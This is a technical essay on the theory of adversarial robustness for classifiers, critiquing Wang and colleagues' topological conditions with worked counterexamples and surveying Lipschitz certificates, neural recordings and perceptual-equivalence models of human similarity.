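The second step in the argument relies on an assumption called continuity almost everywhere. It requires almost every input x to have some positive distance under D₁ within which the classifier's label stays the same. The exceptions are points exactly on the decision boundary, and in a continuous space the chance of drawing one is normally zero. Wang and colleagues consider nearly all popular classifiers, including deep networks, continuous in this sense. They infer that two inputs within a fixed small distance δ₁ of each other get the same label with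 probability one, and the theorems depend on whether that inference is sound.

The first link is a condition on the two distances. For all x and x′,

D₂(x, x′) < δ₂ implies D₁(x, x′) < δ₁

Theorem 4.4 states that a classifier continuous almost everywhere is strong-robust if and only if this condition holds. The chain above gives the "if" part. The proof of the "only if" part supposes that the condition fails, so some pair is close for the oracle but far apart for the classifier. It then assumes that being far apart means having different labels, which would contradict strong-robustness.

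The condition requires inputs that are close under the oracle's distance, D₂, to also be close under the classifier's distance, D₁. The paper describes this as the classifier having a "finer" topology than the oracle. This reverses the usual convention, also given in the paper's appendix, under which the topology of D₁ is the coarser one.

Theorem 4.2 shows that a stronger condition, topological equivalence, is sufficient for strong-robustness. Two feature spaces are topologically equivalent if a one-to-one matching between them is continuous in both directions. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that inputs are close for the classifier exactly when they are close for the oracle. The requirement that inputs close for the classifier also be close for the oracle adds nothing to robustness, but it prevents the classifier from missing differences that the oracle notices.

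The conclusion of both theorems is that the classifier treats qualifying pairs alike with probability exactly one, so η has no effect. It matters only in two further theorems, which cover classifiers that are not continuous almost everywhere, as can happen when the set of inputs is finite. These theorems require the features to match as before and the share of qualifying pairs that straddle the classifier's boundary to be below η. The paper illustrates this with ten inputs and a classifier that has the oracle's features but a badly misplaced boundary, which splits 60% of the qualifying pairs.

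For continuous classifiers, none of the conditions involves the decision rule c₁. Wang and colleagues conclude that the feature map alone determines whether a classifier is strong-robust, and that the decision rule affects only its accuracy.

By Corollary 5.2, a classifier is strong-robust if it uses the same n features as the oracle and each measures distance with a norm, even if the norms differ. This holds because all norms on the same n coordinates, such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞, induce the same topology. The corollary applies to norms on features, so it does not make ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests on pixels interchangeable.

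### One feature too many

An unnecessary feature is one that the classifier uses and the oracle does not. Corollary 5.1 states that a classifier that uses all the oracle's features and at least one more is not strong-robust, however accurate it is, if both distances are norms.

For example, let each input be a pair of numbers (s, t), both between −1 and 1. The oracle uses only s and labels the input "positive" if s > 0. The classifier uses both numbers as features and labels the input "positive" if s + t > 0. In the data, t always equals s, so s + t is 2s and the classifier labels every data point correctly.

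The classifier also does well on a norm-bounded test. At the data point (0.4, 0.4), an ℓ∞ attacker has to lower both numbers by 0.4 to bring s + t down to zero. The oracle's boundary, s = 0, is also 0.4 away, so no classifier that agrees with the oracle could have a larger radius. The two distances are equal at every other data point too, so the classifier has the same robust error as the oracle at every ℓ∞ budget. Under ℓ2 the classifier appears to do better than the oracle, because its boundary is 0.57 away from (0.4, 0.4) and the oracle's is still 0.4 away.

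If s stays fixed and t moves from 0.4 to −0.5, the sum falls to −0.1 and the classifier's answer changes to "negative". The oracle doesn't use t, so D₂ between the two inputs is zero and the true label is still "positive". The new input is therefore an adversarial example for every δ₂ above zero. The norm-bounded test misses it because t has moved by 0.9, which is outside the ball of radius 0.4. Every data point except the corner (−1, −1) has an adversarial example of this kind, since moving t to −s or just past it changes the classifier's answer.

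In the notation of Theorem 4.4, D₂ is 0 for this pair, and D₁ is 0.9 if the classifier measures its features with ℓ∞. In that case, no δ₂ satisfies the condition when δ₁ is 0.9 or less.

Whether the classifier fails the definition itself depends on where the pairs come from, which the definition does not specify. If both inputs come from the data, the classifier agrees with the oracle on both and never splits a qualifying pair. If the inputs may be any two points in the square, then for very small δ₂ the classifier splits about a third of the qualifying pairs. The corollary's conclusion therefore holds only if the pairs may come from anywhere in the square, where s and t can differ, and η is no larger than about a third.

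### Four combinations of features

Wang and colleagues sort classifiers by which of the oracle's features they use and whether they use any that the oracle does not. As before, they assume that the classifier is continuous almost everywhere and that both distances are norms.

| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Some unnecessary ones, and not all of the oracle's | No | No |
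| All of the oracle's, plus unnecessary ones | No | Yes |
| Exactly the oracle's | Yes | Yes |
| Only some of the oracle's, and no others | Yes | No |

The classifier that uses s + t belongs in the second row. A classifier in the third row can be accurate, but this is far from guaranteed, because it can use the right features and still have its boundary in the wrong place.

A "no" in the last column assumes that the missing features carry information the others lack. In the example above, a classifier that used only t would belong in the first row, but it would label every data point correctly because t = s.

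The fourth row contains classifiers that are robust because they respond to too few differences between inputs. In the extreme case, a constant classifier, like the earlier network that answers "truck" for every photograph, is strong-robust for any oracle and any values of δ₂ and η. Wang and colleagues give the example of a constant classifier, call it useless, and conclude that strong-robustness is worth having only together with accuracy.

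A classifier that agrees with the oracle on every input is also strong-robust, because the definition covers only pairs of inputs to which the oracle gives the same label. Perfect accuracy and robustness are therefore compatible, as in Suggala and colleagues' theorem.

### Unnecessary features in practice

For example, a spammer can add words in a font too small for a person to see, and a spam filter that counts words will still count them. Wang and colleagues also cite an attack on two classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. The classifiers relied on superficial features, such as whether the file has a long comment section, and an automated search evaded both every time. Corollary 5.1 contradicts the assumption, common among designers of such systems, that more features can only help.

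The same idea might explain why an adversarial example built for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data may pick up similar unnecessary features, and an attack on those features would then work on all of the networks. The paper offers this as an interpretation and does not test it.

Ilyas and colleagues later proposed a similar and much better-known account. *Ignition Phase* (2025) summarises it as the claim that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the label well but that people often find meaningless or don't notice. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines these features formally. A useful feature correlates with a class, and it is non-robust if a small adversarial change makes it correlate with a different class instead.

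This definition depends on the size of the change, whereas an unnecessary feature is one that the oracle ignores, so a feature can be unnecessary without being less robust. In the two-number example, t is unnecessary but exactly as hard to push past zero as s. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features, and suggests that they do so because each feature an attacker can flip adds to the training loss. Adversarial training under ℓ∞ would not have this reason to drop t, because using s + t gives the same robust error as using s alone.

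Extra features can also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test images on which robust models outperform standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features. In the two-number example, a similar case would be a natural input such as (0.4, −0.5), where the usual link between s and t doesn't hold.

However, features may not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not directly use them. If such bugs are common, removing every unnecessary feature would still leave a classifier open to attack.

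### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested how a network's distance D₁ relates to distance in pixels. They changed every colour value in CIFAR-10 photographs by 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, first in random directions and then in directions chosen by a one-step attack. The network correctly labelled 93.95% of the original photographs, 93.77% after the random changes and 20.92% after the adversarial ones.

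They infer that the images close to a given photograph under D₁ form a very thin ellipsoid in pixel space. An image can move a long way in most directions before the network's features change much, but in a few directions a tiny step is enough to change them. They assume that the corresponding shape for a person has no very thin directions, but they did not measure anyone's D₂.

Siamese training aims to make the network's shape less thin. It passes each photograph and a randomly altered copy through the same network and penalises any difference between the two sets of features. This raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 26.23% to 73.21% at a budget of 8/255, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs. The average size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer, measured up to a cap of 11 colour steps, rose from 4.98 to 8.93.

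A one-step attack gives only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. The 73.21% is probably far too high, because it is close to the best CIFAR-10 results on RobustBench, which came after another decade of work and were measured against much stronger attacks. The experiments also used the ℓ∞ norm on pixels in place of D₂, so they test whether the network's features stay stable under small pixel changes and provide no evidence about how the network's sense of distance compares with a person's.

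### Looking for the oracle's features in the brain

To apply the theorems to photographs, we would need a g₂ for people, which nobody can write down. Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that anyone who could model the oracle would not need a classifier. They reply that in computer security, an exact oracle, such as a program that opens each suspicious file to see what it does, may exist but run too slowly for everyday use. For images, they turn to neuroscience.

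People and other primates recognise objects using the ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) argues that each area re-represents the image until a simple linear rule can identify the object. In one experiment it describes, linear classifiers could accurately tell an object's category from the activity of about 200 IT neurons, despite changes in the object's position and size. More complex classifiers did little better, and the linear ones failed on the same number of simulated V1 neurons. This fits the idea that g₂ ends at IT and that c₂ is a simple rule applied to g₂'s output.

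The evidence covers only part of human vision. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) limit their account to "core" recognition, which takes less than 200 milliseconds. Studying a foggy photograph for a minute before deciding that it shows a ship involves more than core recognition. Much of the evidence also comes from monkeys, and DiCarlo and colleagues note that researchers have not firmly established which human area corresponds to the monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT).

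Wang and colleagues write that their two-part oracle captures this process "exactly", a stronger claim than the neuroscientists make. One could also describe recognition as a single complicated rule applied to the image on the retina. DiCarlo and Cox say the difference between the two descriptions is computationally "largely terminology", but prefer theirs because it fits the anatomy and is more productive for research.

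The choice matters more for the framework, because D₂ depends on where g₂ ends. In the two-number example, suppose the oracle's feature map outputs both s and t, and its decision rule then ignores t. Every label stays the same, but t is now one of the oracle's features, so the classifier that uses s + t moves from the second row of the table to the third. We cannot determine from labels alone which description is right. *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex* reports a similar result for models of the brain, where many different representations can give the same or nearly the same recognition results.

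IT raises this problem because it keeps information that isn't needed to assign a category label. DiCarlo and Cox point out that its neurons preserve an object's position, pose and size, which they consider an advantage because the brain has other uses for this information. If g₂ ends at IT, two photographs of the same cat in different positions are some distance apart under D₂, so a classifier that uses position isn't using an unnecessary feature. Position is unnecessary if g₂ keeps only the information required for the label.

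IT also responds to smaller changes than one might expect of a robust oracle. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran adversarial attacks on 21 recording sites in monkey IT. They built a model of the sites to design small image changes that should alter each site's response, showed the images to the monkey, and refined the model with the results over six days. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. Their true sensitivity could be higher, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model.

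Changes with an ℓ2 length of 1, which people can barely notice, affected the sites. At a length of 10, altered images from a site's least preferred category produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered images from its most preferred category. If D₂ were the largest change at any one site, some changes that people barely notice could count as large. But Guo and colleagues attacked the sites one at a time, so their results do not show how far the whole population's response moves, and a decision rule that pools many sites might hardly be affected.

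The framework also treats g₂ as one fixed map, but recent recordings complicate that assumption. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed macaques about 1,500 images of faces and 1,400 of other objects while recording from IT cells that respond mainly to faces. At first the cells responded to faces and objects according to the same features, in a way suited to detecting a face. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, their code switched in under 20 milliseconds to one suited to telling faces apart. In one of the two areas studied, 62% of the cells clearly reversed their preferences along the main dimensions. Two faces could therefore be close under D₂ at 80 milliseconds and far apart at 140. One could still define a single g₂ by treating the whole sequence of responses as one list of features, but would then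 have to decide how much weight to give each moment.

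## Do the proposed topological conditions guarantee robustness?

Theorem 4.4, the central result of Wang and colleagues, is false. It states that a classifier is strong-robust exactly when its distance D₁ and the oracle's distance D₂ meet a certain condition, but that condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. A weaker version of the theorem is true, and it becomes useful once it includes a measure of scale.

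The paper's published version, *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Samples* (2017), appeared in the workshop track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. There seems to be no published critique of its theorems. The counterexamples and corrected statements below are newly derived from the paper's definitions. Most involve only one or two numbers, so a reader can check them by hand.

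### Finer or coarser?

The condition is that D₂(x, x′) < δ₂ implies D₁(x, x′) < δ₁. If every δ₁ has such a δ₂, the topology of D₁ is coarser than that of D₂. Wang and colleagues call it finer, contrary to their own Definition 10.3. Two simple classifiers show that the theorem fails if we take "finer" literally.

A constant classifier maps every input to the same feature, so D₁ is always zero. The only open sets are then the empty set and the whole space, and no topology is coarser. This classifier is strong-robust for any oracle. If the theorem required a finer topology, the classifier would fail that requirement for every oracle that places at least two inputs a positive distance apart. The condition itself holds, because zero is below any δ₁.

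The opposite problem occurs in the earlier two-feature example, where the oracle uses the sign of s and the classifier uses the sign of s + t. D₂ is |s − s′| and D₁ is the larger of |s − s′| and |t − t′|, so the topology of D₁ is strictly finer. Read literally, the theorem implies that this classifier is strong-robust, but changing t alone can flip its answer.

Replacing "finer" with "coarser" corrects the statement of Theorem 4.4 and the proof of Corollary 5.1, where the same reversal occurs. The proof of Theorem 4.4 needs more work, because it relies on the literal meaning of "finer". Under that meaning, a D₂ ball is open under D₁, but it doesn't follow, as the proof claims, that the D₂ ball fits inside a D₁ ball. Openness means only that each point of the set has some small D₁ ball around it that lies inside the set. In the two-feature example, a D₂ ball is a vertical strip containing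 every value of t, so it doesn't fit inside any small D₁ ball.

The condition is also too weak if it holds only for one pair of limits. No two points of the square are more than 2 apart under D₁, so with δ₁ = 2.1 the condition holds for every δ₂, and we learn nothing about the classifier from it. A comparison of topologies has to cover every δ₁, however small.

Theorem 4.2, which relies on topological equivalence, has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues take equivalence to mean that D₁ < δ₁ exactly when D₂ < δ₂. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms induce the same topology on the plane, but an ℓ2 ball is a disc and an ℓ∞ ball is a square, so no choice of δ₁ and δ₂ makes them coincide.

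Their formula also allows any continuous one-to-one matching between the two feature spaces, even one that pairs unrelated features. Suppose the classifier uses only t and the oracle uses only s. Both feature spaces are the interval from −1 to 1, so they match perfectly. But if we draw pairs of random points from the square, the classifier gives different labels to half of the pairs that the oracle considers close and labels the same. Ruling this out requires the matching to send the classifier's features for each input to the oracle's features for the same input.

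### Strong-robust classifiers that fail the condition

Even with "coarser" in place of "finer", a strong-robust classifier need not meet the condition. Suppose a classifier maps each input (s, t) to the features (s, 1000t) and labels it "positive" if the first feature is above zero. This classifier agrees with the oracle on every input, so it is strong-robust for any δ₂ and η. But the inputs (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.5) are at distance 0 under D₂ and 900 under D₁. No δ₂ satisfies the condition unless δ₁ is more than 2,000, the largest distance possible.

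The proof depends on the false assumption that inputs far apart under D₁ have different labels. Continuity almost everywhere concerns only inputs that are close together. Two photographs of very different cats can be far apart in a network's features and both be labeled "cat".

A small correction cannot fix the "if and only if", as two classifiers with the same features (s, t) show. The first labels a point positive if s > 0, and the second does so if s + t > 0. For random points in the square, the first never gives the two points in a qualifying pair different labels, while the second does so for about a third of qualifying pairs when δ₂ is very small. D₁ and D₂ are the same for both classifiers, so no condition on these distances alone can distinguish them. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the feature map alone determines strong-robustness.

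In the (s, 1000t) example, the condition would hold if we took s alone as the feature map, on the grounds that a classifier does not really use a feature its decision rule ignores. But we would then be choosing the split between features and decision rule after looking at the rule, and every classifier can be split in many ways.

At one extreme, the feature map does nothing and the decision rule is the entire network, so D₁ is a distance between raw inputs. At the other, the feature map outputs the label itself, so D₁ is 0 for inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise. With that second split and δ₁ = 1, the condition requires inputs close under D₂ to get the same label, which nearly assumes the conclusion. The condition still isn't necessary for strong-robustness, because a perfect classifier violates it by giving different labels to two inputs just either side of the true boundary, a pair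 that strong-robustness excludes.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that splitting an arbitrary classifier is difficult. By convention, they split deep networks before the last layer, but their argument that these networks are continuous almost everywhere uses Euclidean distance between raw inputs as D₁, which corresponds to a different split.

Corollary 5.1, which says that one unnecessary feature rules out strong-robustness, fails for the same reason as the theorem, since the (s, 1000t) classifier has an unnecessary feature and is strong-robust. It is true, more narrowly, that two inputs with the same oracle features but different labels from the classifier form an adversarial example at distance zero under D₂. Such a pair exists exactly when the classifier's label depends on something that the oracle's features leave out. But as the two-feature example showed, these pairs can be too rare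 to break strong-robustness.

### Continuity almost everywhere does not mean probability one

The theorem also fails in the other direction, because the paper treats errors near the classifier's boundary as having probability zero. Suppose x is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the classifier answers "positive" above 1/2. For every x other than 1/2, the label stays the same within some distance of x, so the classifier is continuous almost everywhere. If Wang and colleagues' inference were sound, two inputs within a fixed distance of each other would get the same label with probability one.

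To check this, draw x and x′ independently. They lie within 0.1 of each other with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. They lie within 0.1 of each other and on opposite sides of 1/2 with probability 0.01. The classifier therefore gives different labels to 0.01/0.19, or about 5.3%, of the close pairs.

Continuity allows the safe distance to depend on x. At x = 0.49 it is 0.01, and it shrinks to zero as x approaches 1/2, so no fixed distance is safe for all inputs. A randomly drawn pair of inputs has a positive probability of straddling 1/2, even though the probability of drawing exactly 1/2 is zero.

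This becomes a counterexample to the theorem if we add an oracle that answers "positive" above 0.8 and measures distance in the same way as the classifier. The two then share a feature and a metric, so Theorems 4.2 and 4.4 both imply that the classifier is strong-robust. However, 18% of all pairs lie within 0.1 of each other and have the same true label, and the classifier labels the two points differently in 5.6% of these pairs (1% of all pairs). It is therefore not strong-robust for δ₂ = 0.1 and η = 5%. Moving its boundary to 0.8 would reduce this share to zero without changing any feature, so robustness here also depends on the decision rule.

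Wang and colleagues also claim that the probability in the definition of strong-robustness is always 1 or 0 for a classifier that is continuous almost everywhere, but in this example it is 94.4%.

This figure also understates what an attacker can do. Only 5.6% of random qualifying pairs are split, but an attacker who chooses x′ can succeed from 20% of starting points, because any input between 0.4 and 0.6 is within 0.1 of the classifier's boundary. The gap can be far larger in higher dimensions. When Wang and colleagues ran their colour-change test on ImageNet photographs, random changes of 10 colour steps reduced a deep residual network's accuracy from 94.11% to 92.88%, and adversarial ones reduced it to 38.53%. If the definition's pairs came from random changes like these, the network might count as strong-robust for a fairly small η and still misclassify most of the attacked photographs.

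Another measure in the paper, adversarial robustness of classifiers (ARC), comes closer to measuring what an attacker can do. It averages the D₂ distance from each input to the nearest one that gets a different answer, with each distance capped at δ₂. The classifier in the example with boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8 is strong-robust for η = 6%, but its ARC is 0.09, below the maximum of 0.1. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' Theorem 12.3, which states that ARC reaches its maximum if and only if the classifier is strong-robust.

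### A condition with no sense of scale

Part of Theorem 4.4 still holds once the direction is corrected. Define the margin m(x) as the largest distance under D₁ within which the classifier gives every input the same label as x. If m(x) is positive and the topology of D₁ is coarser than that of D₂, then there is some δ > 0 such that every x′ with D₂(x, x′) < δ gets the same label as x. This follows from setting ε = m(x) in the definition of a coarser topology.

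This corrected theorem gives no minimum value for δ. If D₂ is Euclidean distance between images, the condition is the definition of a continuous feature map. Every continuous network meets it, including networks that are very easy to fool. The residual network just described is one of them, and its accuracy fell from 94.11% to 58.33% when the attack changed each colour value by one step.

The condition is even weaker for images stored on a computer, because there are finitely many of them. Under any metric, each image is then a positive distance from its nearest neighbour, so every set of images is open and all metrics give the same topology. If D₂ is a pseudometric, the condition requires that images at distance zero under D₂ are also at distance zero under D₁, but it places no limit on D₁ for any other pair. A separate theory, which defines robustness as a form of continuity for maps between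 collections of sets, has a similar limitation. *Robustness Analysis via Horofunction Compactification* (2026) points out that this notion becomes trivial on discrete spaces, where every monotonic map is robust.

Norms with the same topology can give very different guarantees, although Wang and colleagues summarise Corollary 5.2 with the phrase "norm doesn't matter". The ℓ2 norm of a change to a CIFAR-10 photograph can be up to 55 times its ℓ∞ norm. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values, the factor can reach 388. If a classifier's label is constant within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 around one of these larger photographs, this guarantees a constant label only within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/388. That radius is about a third of one colour step, so the ℓ∞ guarantee doesn't cover any change to a stored image.

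### Adding the missing scale

To put a number on δ, we need a stronger comparison between the two distances. The table lists three, from weakest to strongest. For each, the last column gives a feature of a single number x that meets that comparison but not the next, when D₂ = |x − x′|.

| Comparison | What it requires | Meets this one but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| Topological | For every x and ε, some δ such that D₂ < δ implies D₁ < ε | x², for any number x |
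| Uniform | For every ε, one δ that works for all x | √x, for x from 0 to 1 |
| Lipschitz | One number L such that D₁ ≤ L × D₂ for every pair | (strongest of the three) |

The function x² is continuous, but a step of 0.001 changes it by about 0.002 at x = 1 and by about 2 at x = 1,000, so no single δ works for every x at a given ε. For √x, δ = ε² always works, but the ratio of the change in output to the change in input has no upper limit. Going from 0 to 0.0001 changes √x by 0.01, which is 100 times the step, and going from 0 to 0.000001 changes it by 0.001, which is 1,000 times the step.

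A Lipschitz bound guarantees that the label is constant within a radius of m(x)/L around x under the reference metric. If D₂(x, x′) < m(x)/L, then D₁(x, x′) < m(x), so x and x′ get the same label. The argument does not need a norm and also works for pseudometrics. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) defines Lipschitz functions between pseudometric spaces in the same way, for use with distances between graphs. If D₂(x, x′) = 0, the bound implies that D₁(x, x′) = 0, so a change that does not affect the oracle's features cannot affect the classifier's.

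The same argument gives a corrected sufficient condition for strong-robustness. If D₁ ≤ L × D₂ and a fraction less than η of the qualifying pairs start from an input with margin below Lδ₂, the classifier is {δ₂, η}-strong-robust. In the example with boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8, L is 1 and 22% of the qualifying pairs start within 0.1 of the classifier's boundary, so the condition guarantees strong-robustness for any η above about 22%. The classifier splits only 5.6% of the pairs, because most pairs that start near the boundary do not cross it.

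Different splits of the same classifier into features and decision rule give different but valid guarantees. With the features (s, 1000t), no finite L exists, so we get no guarantee. With s alone, L is 1 and the radius is |s|, the true distance to the boundary.

For a real network and a Euclidean reference, we could use the raw image as the features. L is then 1 and the margin is the exact distance to the decision boundary, but that distance is too hard to compute for most networks. We could instead use the network's final scores, one per class. A single run of the network then gives the margin, but L may be very large, or we may know only a loose upper bound for it.

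### How large is L in practice?

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of certificates based on the final scores. When changes to both inputs and scores are measured in ℓ2, the guaranteed radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 × L. The √2 appears because a change of length 1 in the score vector can change the gap between two scores by up to √2.

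Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has a finite L. A finite L is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and a certificate needs a known and fairly small value. They compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a score gap of 10.2, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 reduces it to zero. By the formula, its L must be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 103. The other network has L = 1 by design and a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.34. Its label is provably constant over more than three times the distance that closes ResNet-56's gap, even though its own gap is 30 times smaller.

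The estimate of L must never be too low, because dividing by an underestimate produces a radius that is too large. This can happen in practice because the standard way to estimate a layer's constant approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which a widely used certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, even though attacks found adversarial examples within the supposedly safe radius.

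Lipschitz certificates now work on large photographs when the reference metric is a norm. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the method to networks with billions of parameters and raises certified accuracy on ImageNet by 8% over earlier work at an ℓ2 radius of 1. The choice of norm still limits what these certificates guarantee. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a change of length 1 spread evenly moves each value by about two thirds of a colour step.

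### Certificates for references that are not norms

Text provides the clearest example of a certificate that does not rely on a norm. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this distance is a metric, even though strings of different lengths do not belong to a common space with a norm.

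In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) bound L for convolutional text classifiers. The Levenshtein distance applies only to the input, since later layers produce sequences of real-valued vectors. For these they use the ERP distance, an extension in which deleting or inserting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the length of their difference. They calculate a constant for each layer and multiply the constants to bound L for the whole network. Dividing the score gap by this bound and rounding down gives a number of edits that cannot change the answer.

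On AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, their best classifier labels 74.80% of unaltered texts correctly. Their method, LipsLev, certifies 38.80% as correct and safe from any single edit, and 13.93% as safe from any two. Trying every edit shows that the true figure for one edit is 62.07%, so LipsLev fails to certify more than a third of the safe texts. But the exhaustive check covers up to 85,686 altered versions of a text and takes 29 seconds on average, whereas LipsLev takes about a hundredth of a second.

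The same paper shows how much the size of L matters. The table gives results for classifying sentences from SST-2 as positive or negative. The first four models differ in how strongly training penalises a large L, and the last has L = 1 by design.

| Training | Accuracy | Bound on L | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 89.0% | 2,850 | 0% |
| Weak penalty | 80.8% | 65 | 0% |
| Medium penalty | 60.1% | 1.4 | 1.7% |
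| Strong penalty | 56.2% | close to 0 | 55.7% |
| L = 1 by design | 62.8% | 1 | 7.3% |

The most accurate model has a finite bound on L, but its certificate covers no sentences. The model with the highest verified accuracy, 55.7%, is almost a constant classifier, since giving every sentence the same label would also be right 55.7% of the time.

The certificate also doesn't depend on the true label. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays wrong throughout the certified region. A small Levenshtein ball, like a norm ball, can contain inputs with different true labels. For example, a single edit turns "the film is not good" into "the film is now good". If the certificate covers that edit, the classifier must be wrong about one of the two sentences.

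Other work provides only part of what a certificate requires. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) defines a pseudometric from a collection of decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of threshold tests. It proves a Lipschitz bound on any linear score built from these trees, but cautions that the bound does not cover arbitrary norm-bounded changes to the input. The pseudometric comes from the classifier's own trees, so it corresponds to D₁. A guarantee under a person's sense of similarity would still require a bound on D₁ in terms of D₂.

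*FSW-GNN* (2024) compares distances between its network's features with an independent distance between graphs, the Tree Mover's Distance, which matches trees grown outward from each node. Under stated assumptions, the feature distance lies between two positive constant multiples of the graph distance. Robustness requires the upper bound. The lower bound prevents the network from giving identical features to graphs that differ under the Tree Mover's Distance, as a constant classifier would. Together, the bounds are a quantitative version of topological equivalence.

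For photographs, *LipSim* (2023) trains a network with L = 1 to imitate DreamSim, an existing model of how alike two images look, and proves that the resulting distance cannot change by more than the ℓ2 length of the change to the pixels. Using this distance as D₂ gives an upper bound on D₂ in terms of pixels, but a certificate needs an upper bound on D₁ in terms of D₂. Bounding D₁ in terms of pixels as well does not provide one. In the two-feature example, D₁ and D₂ are both at most the ℓ∞ distance between inputs, yet for (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.5), D₂ is zero and D₁ is 0.9.

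## Is "looks the same to a person" a metric, an equivalence relation, or neither?

The theorems in the last two sections treat a person's sense of similarity as a pseudometric, D₂. Some researchers start from a simpler judgment, whether two inputs look the same to a person. They disagree about whether this relation is transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. For example, "weighs exactly as much as" is transitive, but "lives next door to" is not.

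### Sorting images into classes that look the same

In *Robustness from Perception*, Mahloujifar, Xiang and colleagues (2021) model looking the same as an equivalence relation, so every image looks the same as itself, order doesn't matter, and the relation is transitive. They prefer a yes-or-no relation to a metric because people don't put numbers on the difference between images that look identical. Under their strict standard, photographs of two different cats don't look the same, even though both are labeled "cat".

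An equivalence relation sorts all images into separate classes. Write [x] for the class of x, which contains every image that looks the same as x. The attacker may replace x with any member of [x], and the classifier f may use random numbers to reach its answer. Its perceptual risk is the average, over inputs x, of

max { Pr[ f(x′) ≠ h(x) ] : x′ in [x] }

This is corrupted-instance risk with [x] in place of the norm ball. Mahloujifar and colleagues also require that h(x) = h(x′) whenever x and x′ look the same. This consistency condition serves the same purpose as truth proximity does for norm balls.

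Their theorem turns ordinary accuracy into robust accuracy. Draw an image x from the data and replace it with a member of [x] chosen uniformly at random. Suppose a classifier f₀ has an error of ε on images resampled in this way. Now build a classifier f that resamples every input within its class and then returns f₀'s answer. The theorem states that the perceptual risk of f is at most ε, and the proof takes three steps:

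1. The attacker replaces x with some x′ in [x]. Because the relation is symmetric and transitive, [x′] and [x] are the same class, so f resamples from the same set whichever image it receives. The attacker's choice has no effect on the chance of a wrong answer.
2. The resampled image z looks the same as x, so h(z) = h(x) by consistency. The answer f₀(z) is therefore wrong for x exactly when it is wrong for z.
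3. On average over the data, the chance that f₀(z) is wrong for z is ε by assumption.

The consistency condition already implies that a robust classifier exists, because it gives the oracle a perceptual risk of zero. The proof adds a method for making a trained classifier robust. This method doesn't work for norm balls, because the balls around x and x′ overlap only partly. Randomized smoothing, an older defence that also classifies random variations of the input, relies on this overlap and gives a weaker guarantee.

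The recipe also requires a way to draw images from [x]. Trying random images until one looks the same as x would practically never succeed. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that a program could draw them efficiently if it had a perfect solver for the problem class NP, which includes many problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

The recipe was tested on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The attacker may fill a 40-by-40-pixel square in the top left corner, about 3% of the image, and two images count as the same if they agree everywhere else. A standard network classifies 99.64% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 1.94% under attack. With resampling, it classifies 99.51% correctly.

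This test shows very little about perception. Anyone can see a patch in the corner of a photograph, so the images that count as equivalent look different. The defender also knows where the patch will be, and resampling overwrites it with random pixels. By the theorem, the attacker's pixels then have no effect, so the experiment measures only how much accuracy the network loses when noise covers one corner.

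### Doppelgängers

Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, does not assume transitivity. The paper takes its central notion from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Two inputs are indiscriminable to a person at a given time, written x ≈ y, if the person is unable at that time to know that they are distinct. Every input is indiscriminable from itself, and the relation is symmetric. It also depends on context, since two images that differ only where nobody is paying attention are indiscriminable until somebody looks there. Kamberov builds four definitions on this relation:

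- The phenomenal neighbourhood of x is the set of all inputs indiscriminable from x. Every member other than x is a Doppelgänger of x.
- Adversarial Doppelgängers are two indiscriminable inputs to which a classifier gives different labels.
- A classifier is perceptually regular if it has no adversarial Doppelgängers.
- A classification problem with m labels is well defined if some perceptually regular classifier uses all m of them.

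Kamberov shows two pictures of a cat that most people cannot tell apart. The network MobileNetV2 labels one "tabby" and the other "Persian", so they are adversarial Doppelgängers. Another attack changes the network's label for a dog from "Labrador" to "Weimaraner" but leaves visible traces, so the altered picture is an adversarial example in the usual sense but not a Doppelgänger.

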